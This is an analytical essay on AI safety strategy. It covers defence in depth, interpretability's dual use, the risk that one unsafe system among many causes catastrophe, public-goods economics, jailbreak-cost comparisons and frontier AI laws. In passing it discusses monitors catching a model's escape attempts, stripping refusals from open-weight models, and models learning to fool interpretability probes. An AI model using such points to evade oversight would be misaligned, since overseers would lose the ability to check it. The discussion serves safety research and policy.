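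When a developer chooses a new safeguard, its failure rate may matter less than what makes it fail. The three layers with a shared cause of failure have a 2% risk of failing together from that cause. Adding a fourth layer that fails only 5% of the time, but from the same cause, leaves the risk of joint failure at about 2%. A layer that fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons would cut it to about 0.6%. Dung and Mai favour more work on interpretability-based safeguards because these seem to fail under different conditions from the usual training methods. A developer would need to understand why each safeguard works to know whether that is true of a particular model.

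## What "defence" and "offence" mean in this debate

The debate uses "defence" and "offence" in at least four ways, depending on the threat. The threat may be a person trying to get past a safeguard, a developer who turns safety research into more powerful AI, an unaligned AI system, or a future that nobody foresaw. Defence in depth belongs to system-by-system safety, since its layers surround one particular model, yet some supporters of interpretability say it is their own work that favours the defender. Both claims can be right because they can refer to different threats.

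### Getting past a safeguard

In computer security, an attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender must stop every attempt. Chatbot filters have the same problem. As Amodei notes, there are a huge number of possible ways around them, and a user who fails with one can try another with almost no effort.

System-by-system safety is the defence. It is robust only if the developer keeps responding to new attacks, because a fixed filter stops fewer of them as people share ways around it. General understanding blocks no attacks by itself, but it might help developers discover that 50 different jailbreaks exploit the same flaw, so that one repair would stop them all.

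The attacker loses much of this advantage if he also has to avoid detection. A burglar who wants to empty a vault unnoticed must get past every camera. If three monitors each detect half of a model's escape attempts, and their failures are independent, the model gets past all three in only one attempt out of eight. But an alarm only helps if somebody acts on it and the attacker cares about setting it off. A user who wants instructions for a weapon may not mind an alarm that sounds after the answer has arrived.

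Interpretability can help either side in this kind of contest. Barez and colleagues list malicious exploitation among the risks of interpretability. For example, if researchers find the activity that makes an open-weight model refuse harmful requests, the developer can strengthen it in the next version, but anyone who has downloaded the current version can use the same finding to remove the refusals.

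### Research with a defender's advantage

In research policy, the question is who gains more from a discovery. The safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, in *The Defender’s Advantage of Interpretability* (2022), says that research has a defender's advantage if it improves alignment much more than capabilities. Most technology is dual-use, but to varying degrees. He expects research into walls to help defenders more, and research into making viruses more capable to help attackers more.

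Hobbhahn takes his model from biosecurity, where some scientists make a virus more dangerous to learn how to stop it. He objects that this research is certain to create the more dangerous virus but may never produce a working vaccine. Even if it does, somebody could alter the virus to evade the vaccine, or release the virus before anyone could distribute enough doses. A broad-spectrum vaccine is a better defence because it protects against a whole family of viruses without requiring its designers to identify the deadliest one first. Ventilation and protective equipment are better still in this respect.

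He then gives six criteria on which interpretability might have the advantage. He uses "interpretability" broadly, to include most scientific study of neural networks, so his argument covers much of general understanding. Some of the criteria have held up better than others.

| Criterion | Hobbhahn's case | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate benefit | A good tool would help safety at once, for example by showing which AI to switch off, while better capabilities would take further work | The further work may be small once a designer has the idea |
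| No new capabilities needed | Researchers can study weak models as well as strong ones | A very capable model might hide information from the tools |
| No deployment needed | Researchers can inspect a model during training, or run only part of it | Some failures depend on real users and tools |
| Generality | Ideas from image networks carried over to language models | Newer designs make some methods harder to apply |
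| Preparation | Weak, because nobody can interpret a network that does not exist yet | Simplex has since predicted structure before training, in small networks |
| Necessity | Alignment probably requires detailed understanding, while capabilities can advance by trial and error | Barak thinks people can secure a property without knowing the details |

Interpretability does well on the criteria about new capabilities and deployment, which concern how dangerous the research is to carry out. It does less well on immediate benefit, which matters more for dual use. Hobbhahn himself expects the advantage to disappear when people understand a system well enough to improve it but not well enough to know why it improved. His example is scaling laws, which helped developers build better models without explaining them.

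Methods for making each system safe also differ in their advantage. A filter against requests for weapons does almost nothing to make a model more capable, so by Hobbhahn's definition it has a larger advantage than a theory of learning. Training a model to follow instructions makes it do what people want, which is, for now, also a good way to make the industry grow. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a short polemic against interpretability's popularity, argues that ChatGPT could never have reached 100 million users so quickly if it had not been helpful.

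### Does interpretability speed up AI?

The polemic's title refers to the space race. Landing a rocket at a chosen place on the Moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, so engineers who believed they were working for science were also working on missiles. Interpretability researchers may be in a similar position, because if they show where a network wastes computation, an AI company can remove the waste and build a stronger product.

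Elliot Mckernon and Justin Shovelain give real examples in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023). Two papers on capabilities cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation, and DeepMind's language model Chinchilla outperformed its competitors after researchers found a better rule for how large a model should be for a given amount of computing power. Another example, from the rocket analogy, is Hyena, an efficient design for language models whose creators tested it on benchmarks from mechanistic interpretability.

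Chinchilla is a good example of general understanding, but not of interpretability, since nobody had to look inside a network to find the rule. It suggests that learning theory may be at least as dual-use as interpretability. None of the examples shows how much time the discoveries saved, and engineers might have found the same designs a few months later by trial and error.

The effect may also have been small because developers seldom use interpretability. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis which found that other researchers mostly take ideas from interpretability papers and rarely credit them with a change to training or design. This is some reassurance that interpretability has not sped up AI much, but it also counts against the claim that interpretability makes AI safer. If the research becomes useful enough to prevent a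 catastrophe, it will probably also be useful enough to speed up AI.

Mckernon and Shovelain worry most about AI systems that interpret themselves. OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. A system that could explain its own neurons and write good code might improve itself faster than people could follow. Mckernon and Shovelain therefore consider it safer to make AI understandable to people than to other AI. They also consider it safer to study a model's values than its plans, because understanding how it plans could help make it plan better.

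#### Olah's bet

Chris Olah accepts that his interpretability research probably speeds up AI, but bets that the benefits are larger. According to Hubinger, Olah thinks the result depends mainly on whether engineers who understand a network can design better models than an automated search. If they can, AI will advance faster, but the field will also move to deliberate design, which he expects to help alignment a great deal. If they can't, interpretability won't bring that benefit, but it won't speed up AI either, and people can still use it for audits.

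The bet is attractive if interpretability speeds up AI only by moving developers to deliberate design, but it could also speed up AI without that move. A company might take one useful idea from interpretability, such as the importance of induction heads, and go on building models by trial and error. The few known examples look more like this than like either of Olah's two outcomes.

Goodfire, a company founded to apply interpretability, is now attempting something close to deliberate design. Its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, explains the plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. A model trained on solutions to mathematics problems written in the voice of a pirate will learn some mathematics, but it will also learn to talk like a pirate. McGrath wants developers to see both lessons inside the network and keep only the mathematics. The same method might let them discard the unwanted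 lessons that cause emergent misalignment.

An early result, Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, concerns hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemma-3-12B to detect false claims and assess attempts to correct them. They used the probes' scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations without doing worse on standard benchmarks. Only about 10 percentage points of this came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Most of the rest came from corrections inserted as the model wrote, which also stopped early errors from leading to later ones. The training cost about $2,500. For the same money, an AI judge with web search could have supplied rewards for only three to five training steps instead of about 360.

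Reducing hallucinations makes a model safer for a patient who asks about a drug, and also easier to sell. It is therefore hard to say whether research on hallucinations is "defensive", and a company has good reason to fund it either way.

#### Using up the test

Goodfire's approach also raises Olah's worry that a network trained this way may only learn to look sound. Critics call such training "the most forbidden technique". Their objection, as *Goodfire and training on interpretability* describes it, is that the training eventually degrades the tool developers need to check the model.

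Goodfire tried to avoid this by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so training could reward the new model for what it wrote but not for rearranging its activations to fool the probes. The probes still worked on the new model afterwards. This is encouraging, but hallucinations are a mild test, because a model trying to deceive its developers would have more to gain from hiding its reasons.

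Neel Nanda argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that nobody yet knows how easily such training breaks interpretability tools, and that interpretability has not yet proved useful as a test. He describes its use in Anthropic's published assessments as experimental and "non-load-bearing". He worries more about developers repeatedly retraining a probe as the model changes, because this could teach the model to resist every probe. McGrath suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another, but admits that this helps less if all the tools depend on the same assumptions about neural networks.

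#### Cars in the fog

In *Big Picture AI Safety*, Ajeya Cotra compares AI development to several cars driving through fog, with piles of gold and spikes along the way and a cliff at the end. If someone clears the fog, the drivers will go faster to reach the gold. Cotra would still clear it if the cars are generally heading for the spikes and the cliff, because drivers who can't see these hazards will hit them. She opposes research that adds only "raw horsepower", but favours research that greatly improves understanding or control, even if it speeds AI up.

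Cotra's argument depends on where the cars are going. If most of them were already on a safe road, the extra speed would be a drawback with little benefit to offset it. The argument also depends on what the drivers see first. Soares expects a science of AI to bring power before safety, which in this analogy means that the drivers will see the gold long before the cliff. McGrath compares AI to a speeding bus with a fogged-up mirror, and adds that the steering wheel isn't properly connected, so clearing the fog would help the passengers see the cliff but not avoid it. Cotra's analogy also has each car going over the cliff alone, whereas one AI system might take everyone with it.

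#### Can anyone sort research in advance?

All these arguments assume that people can tell which research is dangerous. Richard Ngo doubts this in *Defining alignment research* (2024). Physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that also govern objects on Earth, and he expects major discoveries about neural networks to be just as hard to confine to one use. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Those who think alignment is extremely hard tend to regard most existing safety research as useless or harmful, while others defend even RLHF, which helped make chatbots a commercial success.

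One reader proposed classifying research by the researcher's goal instead. Ngo replied that someone could then read all of Olah's papers and still not know whether Olah was an alignment researcher. Ngo prefers to judge broad types of research, which is also the most sensible way to use Hobbhahn's criteria. The criteria can help a funder choose between fields, but they can't show that a particular discovery will be harmless.

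Researchers could also limit the harm by keeping some results private. Mckernon and Shovelain compare this to the few secure laboratories that still hold smallpox. One reply to Hobbhahn warns that a future AI will probably train on the whole internet, so it would learn how to fool any tool that had been published. But secrecy weakens the main advantage of general understanding, which is that many developers can use it, including those the researchers have never met.

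### AI systems that defend against other AI systems

A third use of the metaphor sets aligned AI systems against unaligned ones. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* treats a potentially unaligned or hostile AI capable of taking over the world as the offence, and the AI systems that protect against it as part of the defence. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) gives a modest example from existing technology. It describes models that learn the patterns of normal activity and of attacks, from phishing emails to malicious DNA designs, and can then contain a threat before a person notices it.

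System-by-system safety is the defence here as well, because somebody has to build each defender and make it safe. If this defence worked, it would be robust against developers who refuse to cooperate, since the defenders would also protect people from those developers' systems. Whether aligned systems could do this is a separate question, but they would start at a disadvantage because they have to obey the law and a hostile AI does not.

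*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* argues that defensive AI needs at least the capabilities that would make hostile AI a threat. If so, building it resembles the virus research that Hobbhahn criticises, because the developers are certain to create a dangerous capability and can only hope that the alignment works. Such a project is defensive in a contest between AI systems but offensive by the standards of research policy. If the alignment fails without anyone noticing, the system built for defence becomes a threat itself. General understanding might help people detect the failure in time.

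### A guard against whatever comes

One can also read the two routes as strategies. General understanding is the defensive strategy, in which people accept that they don't know which AI systems will appear, who will build them or how they will fail, and look for knowledge that should be useful in most cases. Aligning a particular system is the offensive strategy, in which people try to win by building a good one.

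Suppose a company spends five years aligning a model that it hopes will do the remaining safety research. If a competitor finishes first with a different design, most of that work may be wasted, whereas knowledge of how networks acquire goals might still apply to the competitor's model. But if the company succeeds first, it may achieve more than any amount of general knowledge would have.

*Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment* gives some support to the defensive strategy. It describes several possible worlds, including one called Basinland, in which AI can still fail but does not work against its developers. The best research strategy differs between the worlds, but the same few open questions about intelligence, learning and oversight matter in all of them. Anyone unsure which world we are in therefore has a reason to work on those questions.

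Others use the labels the opposite way round, so that making each system safe is the defensive strategy. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak wants defence in depth, with steady work on safety before and after each release. He expects no single moment at which AI becomes generally intelligent and no magic insight, and he rejects the hope that a brilliant AI scientist will arrive and solve the safety problem.

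General understanding can likewise be part of an attempt to win. Olah has described "microscope AI", a model that people would never allow to act. Researchers would train it to predict the world, then use interpretability tools to read out what it had learned. According to Hubinger, a group with excellent tools and a strong lead might use such models long enough to work out how to align more active ones, or to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Olah thinks microscope AI is unlikely to be competitive, so he is mostly hoping for other benefits from interpretability.

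### Knowledge that nobody uses

Under any meaning of defence, understanding protects people only when someone applies it, so adoption matters as much as breadth. Suppose a discovery leads to a method that would halve the risk from any model, but only a quarter of developers use it. If every developer contributes equally to the total risk, the total falls by 12.5%. A crude filter that cuts each model's risk by only 15% would reduce the total more if every developer installed it.

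Orgad and colleagues explain why interpretability so often stops before this point. Journals and conferences reward new methods more than useful ones, and many experiments use small models and artificial tasks. Outsiders find the tools hard to use. Most methods also need a model's weights, which the owners of the most powerful models usually keep private. Even at a 2025 workshop on making interpretability actionable, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable.

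*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that developers have used mechanistic interpretability to supplement their alignment tests of some leading systems, but that nobody knows how much practical value the techniques add beyond other methods.

### Why there is no single balance

Political scientists developed the idea of an offence-defence balance to explain why states go to war. Defined precisely, the balance is the attacker's cost of achieving some aim divided by the defender's cost of preventing it, so a ratio above one favours the defence. The ratio applies only to a particular attacker, aim and defender, though people often write as if a technology, or even AI as a whole, had a balance of its own.

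Combining the ratios doesn't solve the problem, because an average wouldn't help someone decide what to protect. Suppose AI makes breaking into a bank's computers four times as expensive as protecting them, but makes containing a disease 100 times as expensive as spreading it. The ratios of attack cost to defence cost are then 4 and 0.01. Their ordinary average is about 2, which suggests that defence has the advantage. Their geometric mean, the usual way to average ratios, is 0.2, which suggests that attacking costs a fifth as much as defending.

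A defensive technology can also make an attack more attractive. A state that could shoot down every incoming missile would have less to fear from retaliation and might be more willing to strike first. Even broad-spectrum vaccines could have this effect, because a government that had secretly vaccinated its own population could release a virus without much danger to itself. The same vaccine would protect other countries too if their populations received it.

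Interpretability might likewise favour the defence when a company audits its own model and the offence when a stranger uses it to remove the safeguards from a downloaded one. Better protection in one area may do little for overall safety. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* finds that the balance varies between domains, and warns that a hostile AI might need to win in only one of them to break the whole defence.

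## The objection that one unsafe system is enough

Neither route gives anyone power over a developer who ignores its results. The blogger dynomight illustrates this with a short story in *The second system problem*. A careful person solves the very hard problem of how to build an AI that would never hurt anyone, and then builds one. A careless person sees how good it is, builds another without the precautions, and everyone dies.

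The objection behind the story has four premises:

1. Many developers will build powerful AI systems.
2. At least one of those systems will be unsafe.
3. One unsafe system is enough to cause a catastrophe.
4. Knowing how to make AI safe does not compel anyone to do it.

If all four are true, a catastrophe follows however well researchers understand or align the other systems. Someone who favours general understanding can object that a company that aligns its own model leaves every other model unchanged. Someone who favours system-by-system safety can reply that a careless company will also ignore a theory of neural networks. Both are right, because system-by-system safety has to succeed for every powerful system, and every developer of a powerful system has to apply the general understanding. The objection alone therefore can't decide between the two routes.

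Whether one unsafe system is enough to cause a catastrophe depends on what counts as a catastrophe and on what people and other AI systems could do to stop it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, sets the threshold at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable harm of another kind. One system could cause a financial loss that large much more easily than it could wipe out humanity.

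### How the risk grows with the number of systems

Suppose that each of N systems has the same chance p of being unsafe, and that the systems fail independently. One system is safe with probability 1 − p, so all of them are safe with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one is unsafe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Chance that each system is unsafe | 10 systems | 100 systems | 500 systems |
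|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

If each system independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, at least one unsafe system is more likely than not once there are 69 of them. Cutting the chance per system to 0.1% reduces the chance of at least one unsafe system among 100 to about 10%. While this overall chance is small, it roughly equals the number of systems times the chance that each is unsafe, so it hardly changes if developers make each system ten times safer but build ten times as many.

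It isn't obvious what to count as a system. A million people using the same chatbot all use the same weights, so a hidden goal in those weights counts as one failure. But each new release is another chance to fail, and so is a downloaded model that somebody has altered. A developer who releases a model every two months adds six chances a year. N can therefore keep growing even if no new company enters the market.

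The formula also assumes that every unsafe system causes a catastrophe. If only one unsafe system in 50 would, the chance that any given system causes a catastrophe falls from 1% to 0.02%, and the chance that at least one of 100 systems does falls from 63% to about 2%. The objection therefore depends heavily on the premise that one unsafe system is enough.

The formula also gives every system the same p, which hides differences between developers. Suppose 99 careful developers each have a system with a 0.01% chance of being unsafe, and one careless developer has a system with a 20% chance. The chance that at least one system is unsafe is then 20.8%. Halving the risk of all 99 careful developers' systems lowers this only to 20.4%, while halving the risk of the careless developer's system lowers it to 10.9%. Further safety work at the most careful companies may therefore reduce the total risk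 very little unless other companies copy it.

### When systems fail together

AI systems do not fail independently, because developers use similar designs and train on much of the same text, and many products are copies or adaptations of a few models. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, cites the concern that agents built from the same components could share vulnerabilities. Of the papers it found that connect the two fields, only six dealt with the idea that individually safe systems may be unsafe together.

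Evan Hubinger expects what he calls a homogeneous takeoff, in which nearly all powerful AI systems are about equally aligned or misaligned. He argues that training a leading model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use a copy of somebody else's. The few that train their own will copy a method that has already worked, because nobody wants to risk billions of dollars on an untested one. Developers will also use the first powerful systems to help build later ones, so the later systems should share many of the same properties. Hubinger concludes that the alignment of the first very capable system matters enormously, even if many others follow.

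Suppose there is a 2% chance that the industry's shared training method has a hidden flaw, and that the flaw would give each system a 50% chance of being unsafe. If there is no flaw, every system is safe. Overall, each system has a 1% chance of being unsafe, as in the top row of the table. The chance that at least one of 100 systems is unsafe is only about 2%, compared with 63% if they failed independently. But if the flaw exists, about 50 systems will be unsafe at the same time.

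Correlated failures make harm more likely when safeguards are layered around one system. Among separate systems, however, a single failure may be enough to cause harm, so shared causes make harm less frequent but more widespread. They also leave fewer sound systems to help when it occurs.

If all 100 systems shared a method, general understanding would be more valuable, because researchers who found a flaw in that method could fix every system with one repair. Auditing one model for a flaw specific to it would not help other developers. But a shared method also makes a mistaken theory more dangerous, since all the developers who relied on the theory would miss the same flaw. Auditing each system has a similar weakness, because a hundred audits with the same defective tool may be hardly more informative than one.

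A critic of Hubinger's argument expects AI systems to use similar learning algorithms but be fine-tuned on different data, since companies will adapt models to different jobs. Hubinger replies that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system mostly changes which task it does and leaves its aims unchanged. Emergent misalignment is evidence against this for current models, since narrow fine-tuning can change much more than the task, and the size of the effect varies widely between models. Hubinger was writing about much more capable systems, whose aims might be harder to change, but nobody has shown this.

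He also thinks developers have a selfish reason to copy alignment methods, because almost anyone who pays for an AI wants it to do what they ask. This is a good reply to premise 4 where misalignment would spoil the product. It is much weaker for misuse, because an AI that does what a terrorist wants is aligned with its user, and a filter that stops a stranger from making a weapon protects people who may never be customers.

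### Discovery needs one success, application needs everyone

Economists call something a public good, such as a stable climate, if nobody can easily be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that individual efforts can combine into a public good in different ways. Varian explains two of them in *System Reliability and Free Riding* using a city under attack. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, its defence is a best-shot good, since one excellent builder can protect everyone. If it has a single wall and each citizen builds part of it, its defence is a weakest-link good, since attackers will come over the lowest part.

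Discovering how neural networks acquire their goals would be a best-shot good, because one team has to succeed only once and then everyone can read the result. Applying the discovery is close to a weakest-link good if one unsafe system is enough for a catastrophe. The usual example of a weakest-link good in the economist Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods is the eradication of a disease, which fails if a single country lets the disease survive. AI Impacts (2016), a group that studies the future of AI, used Barrett's classification to draw a similar distinction. It compared the technical problems of AI safety to defence against asteroids, which one country could provide for the whole world. It put restraint by governments that might race to build AI in a different category, with the non-use of nuclear weapons, because both require every country to refrain from doing something.

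An example in which developers adopt a safety method shows how much the difference matters. Suppose 100 developers each build one system, and each system built without the method has a 1% chance of being unsafe. The table gives the chance that at least one system is unsafe, both when the method is good and when it is perfect.

| Developers who adopt the method | Method cuts the risk to 0.1% | Method removes the risk |
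|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 50 | 42% | 39% |
| 90 | 17% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0% |

A perfect method that 90 of 100 developers use leaves about as much risk as a good but imperfect method that all 100 use. If only half the developers adopt a method, perfecting it lowers the risk by only three percentage points. The actual risk is probably higher, because developers who skip a safety method are likely to be careless in other ways.

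#### Who has a reason to make the effort?

Hirshleifer's theory predicts that people shirk least when everyone's effort is needed, as with a weakest-link good, because no one can rely on others to make up for their own neglect. They shirk more with a best-shot good because each person hopes that somebody else will do the work. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found strong support for the theory in experiments where participants chose one after another. Hirshleifer thought it could also explain why people so often behave unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each member doing their part.

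On this account, too few people will pay for basic research on general understanding, but developers will be fairly willing to apply what it discovers. That willingness depends on developers having similar costs and caring about the same outcome. Varian analyses the case where they differ.

In his model, each participant gains v if the system works and loses c for each unit of effort. Suppose ten developers each value success at 1, and the chance of success is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the effort of the least careful developer. Each extra unit of effort then helps less than the one before. A developer acting alone would stop once further effort lost them more than it gained, which happens when the chance of success reaches 1 − c. For nine of the developers, c is 0.1, so each would stop at 90% if acting alone. For the tenth, c is 0.5, so that developer stops at 50%. The other nine gain nothing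 by making more effort than the tenth, so they stop at 50% too.

The best result for the ten developers together would be 86%, which depends on their average cost of 0.14, but the reluctant developer would have to do more than is in its own interest to reach it. Adding developers makes matters worse, because a larger group is more likely to include one with a very high cost. Unlike in the model, a real company that exceeds the lowest standard still protects its own users and reputation.

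By this model, research would help most if it lowered the reluctant developer's cost. Cutting that cost from 0.5 to 0.2 would raise the chance of success from 50% to 80%, while cutting the other nine developers' cost from 0.1 to 0.01 would change nothing. dynomight regards stopping unsafe AI as mostly separate from the technical problem of alignment, and lists regulation, secrecy, limits on hardware and worldwide surveillance as possible answers. But the two problems are connected, because fewer developers have a reason to refuse a safety method when its cost is lower. Either general understanding or years of practical work on one company's models might produce such a method.

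Costs and benefits probably do differ in AI. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company pays for its own safety measures but gets only part of the benefit, so it may be tempted to rely on the efforts of others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point about developers who restrict dangerous capabilities or protect their model weights from theft.

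More hopefully, Blomquist and colleagues also suggest that a few powerful states may form what economists call a privileged group, whose members gain so much from a public good that they will pay for it regardless of what others do. A government might fund safety research because it would benefit even if no other country contributed. This works well for a best-shot good but less well for a weakest-link good, because a government that publishes a method for the whole world still can't install it in another country's laboratories.

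### How uneven safety was in 2026

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published the clearest evidence so far that some developers leave known defences unused. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares how well four leading models resisted attempts to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

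| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every field; $24 for cyber attacks alone |

The highest figure is more than 500 times the lowest. An attacker refused by one model can try another, so the protection that Fable 5 gives the public depends partly on Grok 4.5's safeguards. FAR.AI also reports that every weakness it found was of a known type with an existing defence, and that other leading developers already used these defences in their products.

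This strongly supports premise 4. The knowledge existed, and competitors had shown that it worked at scale, but two major developers had not applied it well enough. This also weakens the case that better understanding is what the world lacks most, at least for this danger. FAR.AI says that closing the gap needs no scientific breakthrough, and credits the better results to more than a year of steady investment. Those results came from system-by-system safety work, which other developers could copy.

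The comparison covers only misuse. A model that resists every jailbreak may still have dangerous aims of its own, and preventing that may well require knowledge we lack rather than more effort. FAR.AI also stresses that its results are a minimum standard, because it did not try every possible attack and a skilled attacker could do better than its estimates imply. Someone who obtains harmful information from a model must still use it to carry out a real-world attack.

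Open-weight models make the gap harder to close, because people can remove their safeguards. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long these models take to catch up. For each one, he counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on a general index of ability to when its weights became public. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, and 93 days had passed since Claude Fable 5.1 reached its level. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date.

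Earlier flagship models had similar delays at release, such as 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI, a research group, used a different index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Both measures are of general ability, but a particular dangerous skill might spread faster or more slowly. The companies may also have had stronger unreleased models, which would mean their real lead was longer.

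If these figures are a fair guide, a company that discovers a dangerous ability in its newest public model has two to six months before anyone can download a similarly capable model. During that time it can warn others and help them prepare. After that, the filters on its servers protect only against misuse by people who use those servers. This supports premise 1, since the people who can run and alter a powerful system soon far outnumber the companies that can afford to train one.

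A lead of 64 days also counts against part of Hubinger's argument. He accepts that more reckless groups will eventually be able to build an equivalent of the first advanced AI, but he expects the leading systems to be so far ahead by then that the reckless groups' systems pose little danger. A 64-day lead gives the leading systems little time to get that far ahead. His argument could still hold later if training becomes so expensive that nobody gives away the results.

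### What the state laws require, and whom they miss

Understanding how to make AI safe does not compel developers to apply that knowledge, but a law can. For many dangerous technologies, governments require precautions that some companies would not take voluntarily. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a mandate could even raise AI companies' profits. Careful companies have a stake in how their rivals behave, because one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, much as the Three Mile Island accident turned the American public against nuclear power.

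Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, protects employees who report dangers, and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the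 first state law to require such audits.

These laws could modestly raise adoption. In Varian's model, participants who act in turn and can see one another's efforts avoid the worst outcomes, in which everyone does little because they expect little from the rest. A company's published framework gives rivals some information about its efforts, and an audit would make that information more reliable, but the most reluctant participant would still limit what the group can achieve.

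Publishing a safety plan also doesn't make a company's systems safe. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) concludes that the framework leaves OpenAI free to skip the precautions. It adds that even if OpenAI dealt with all the risks from its own systems, other developers might still release dangerous ones. A law requiring companies to disclose their frameworks helps outsiders notice such gaps but doesn't close them.

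Varian's analysis of liability suggests a stronger kind of law, a negligence rule. The court sets a standard of due care, and anyone who falls below it must pay the others if the system fails. Each participant then has a reason to meet the standard as long as the others do. Under strict liability, whoever causes a failure pays for it, whether or not they were careful. Varian shows that this is not enough for a weakest-link good, which needs everyone's effort, because a participant who expects full compensation has no reason to make an effort.

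Such a rule needs a standard that a court can apply, and FAR.AI has proposed one for safeguards against misuse, based entirely on defences that some developers already use. No such standard exists for hidden misalignment, so a court or regulator would first need the mature science that Soares calls for. Even with a standard, the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that would cost far more than the company is worth or leave nobody alive to sue.

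The laws also don't cover many of the people the objection is about. A revenue threshold of $500 million excludes small companies, research groups, and individuals who download a model and train away its refusals. California's definition of a frontier model also sets a threshold of 10^26 operations in training. As developers learn to train strong models with less computation, a fixed threshold will cover fewer of those models.

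Developers abroad are even harder to control. A state can fine a foreign company that does business there, but it has little power over one that merely posts its weights online. AI Impacts notes that no world government can impose safety rules on every country, and that Barrett's weakest-link goods require universal minimum standards, which are often hard to enforce. It finds some hope in the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which has lasted since 1945 even though some states could have gained a military advantage by breaking it. But the whole world would notice a nuclear strike, whereas someone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model in private.

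Audits may also come too late. Illinois will require one a year, and in December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public proprietary one. An auditor could find a dangerous ability in a company's model months after a model of similar strength became available to download.

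## Whether safe AI systems could stop an unsafe one

Laws and audits will probably miss some unsafe systems, so people may come to rely on other AI systems to contain them. If that worked, it would undermine the premise that one unsafe system is enough to cause a catastrophe. Among a hundred systems, at least one is likely to be unsafe, but that would hardly matter if the other 99 could stop it. Adam Gleave, one of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, called it an open question whether a reasonably careful AI company is enough to prevent a takeover. He thought the world was so vulnerable that an AI no more capable than he is could pose a serious risk if it could copy itself and run cheaply.

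### Barak's case for survival

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Boaz Barak argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. His example is Kim Jong Un, whom he considers one of the most misaligned people ever. North Korea has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, each at least as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. With those weapons it might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor, isolated and surrounded by stronger countries. Barak concludes that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's.

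He measures power, roughly, in computing resources, which people can spend on attack, on defence or on neutral, profitable work. Societies keep order today because they spend much more on protection than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on attacks. AI makes each unit of spending more effective for both sides. Suppose attackers have resources A, defenders have D, and AI multiplies their effectiveness by a and d. If a unit of defence used to offset a unit of attack, the defence holds as long as

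D/A > a/d

A society that spends 100 times as much on defence as its enemies spend on attack could tolerate AI that helps attackers up to 100 times as much as it helps defenders. Barak accepts that AI may help attackers more, but he doubts that the difference is unlimited.

He also expects very large attacks to be disproportionately hard. Killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones, and killing everyone would be extremely hard. He is not sure that attackers are short of intelligence. Better intelligence would have helped the defenders most at Pearl Harbor, on September 11 and on October 7, and the attackers might have called off their plans if they had foreseen the consequences.

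Barak therefore rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that at some level of technology civilisation will be devastated by default. Barak thinks that if aligned systems are dominant, they will discover each dangerous technology first, giving people time to prepare. Bostrom assumed in 2019 that governments can do little to prevent such disasters, but during the Covid-19 pandemic they showed that they can act quickly and impose harsh restrictions.

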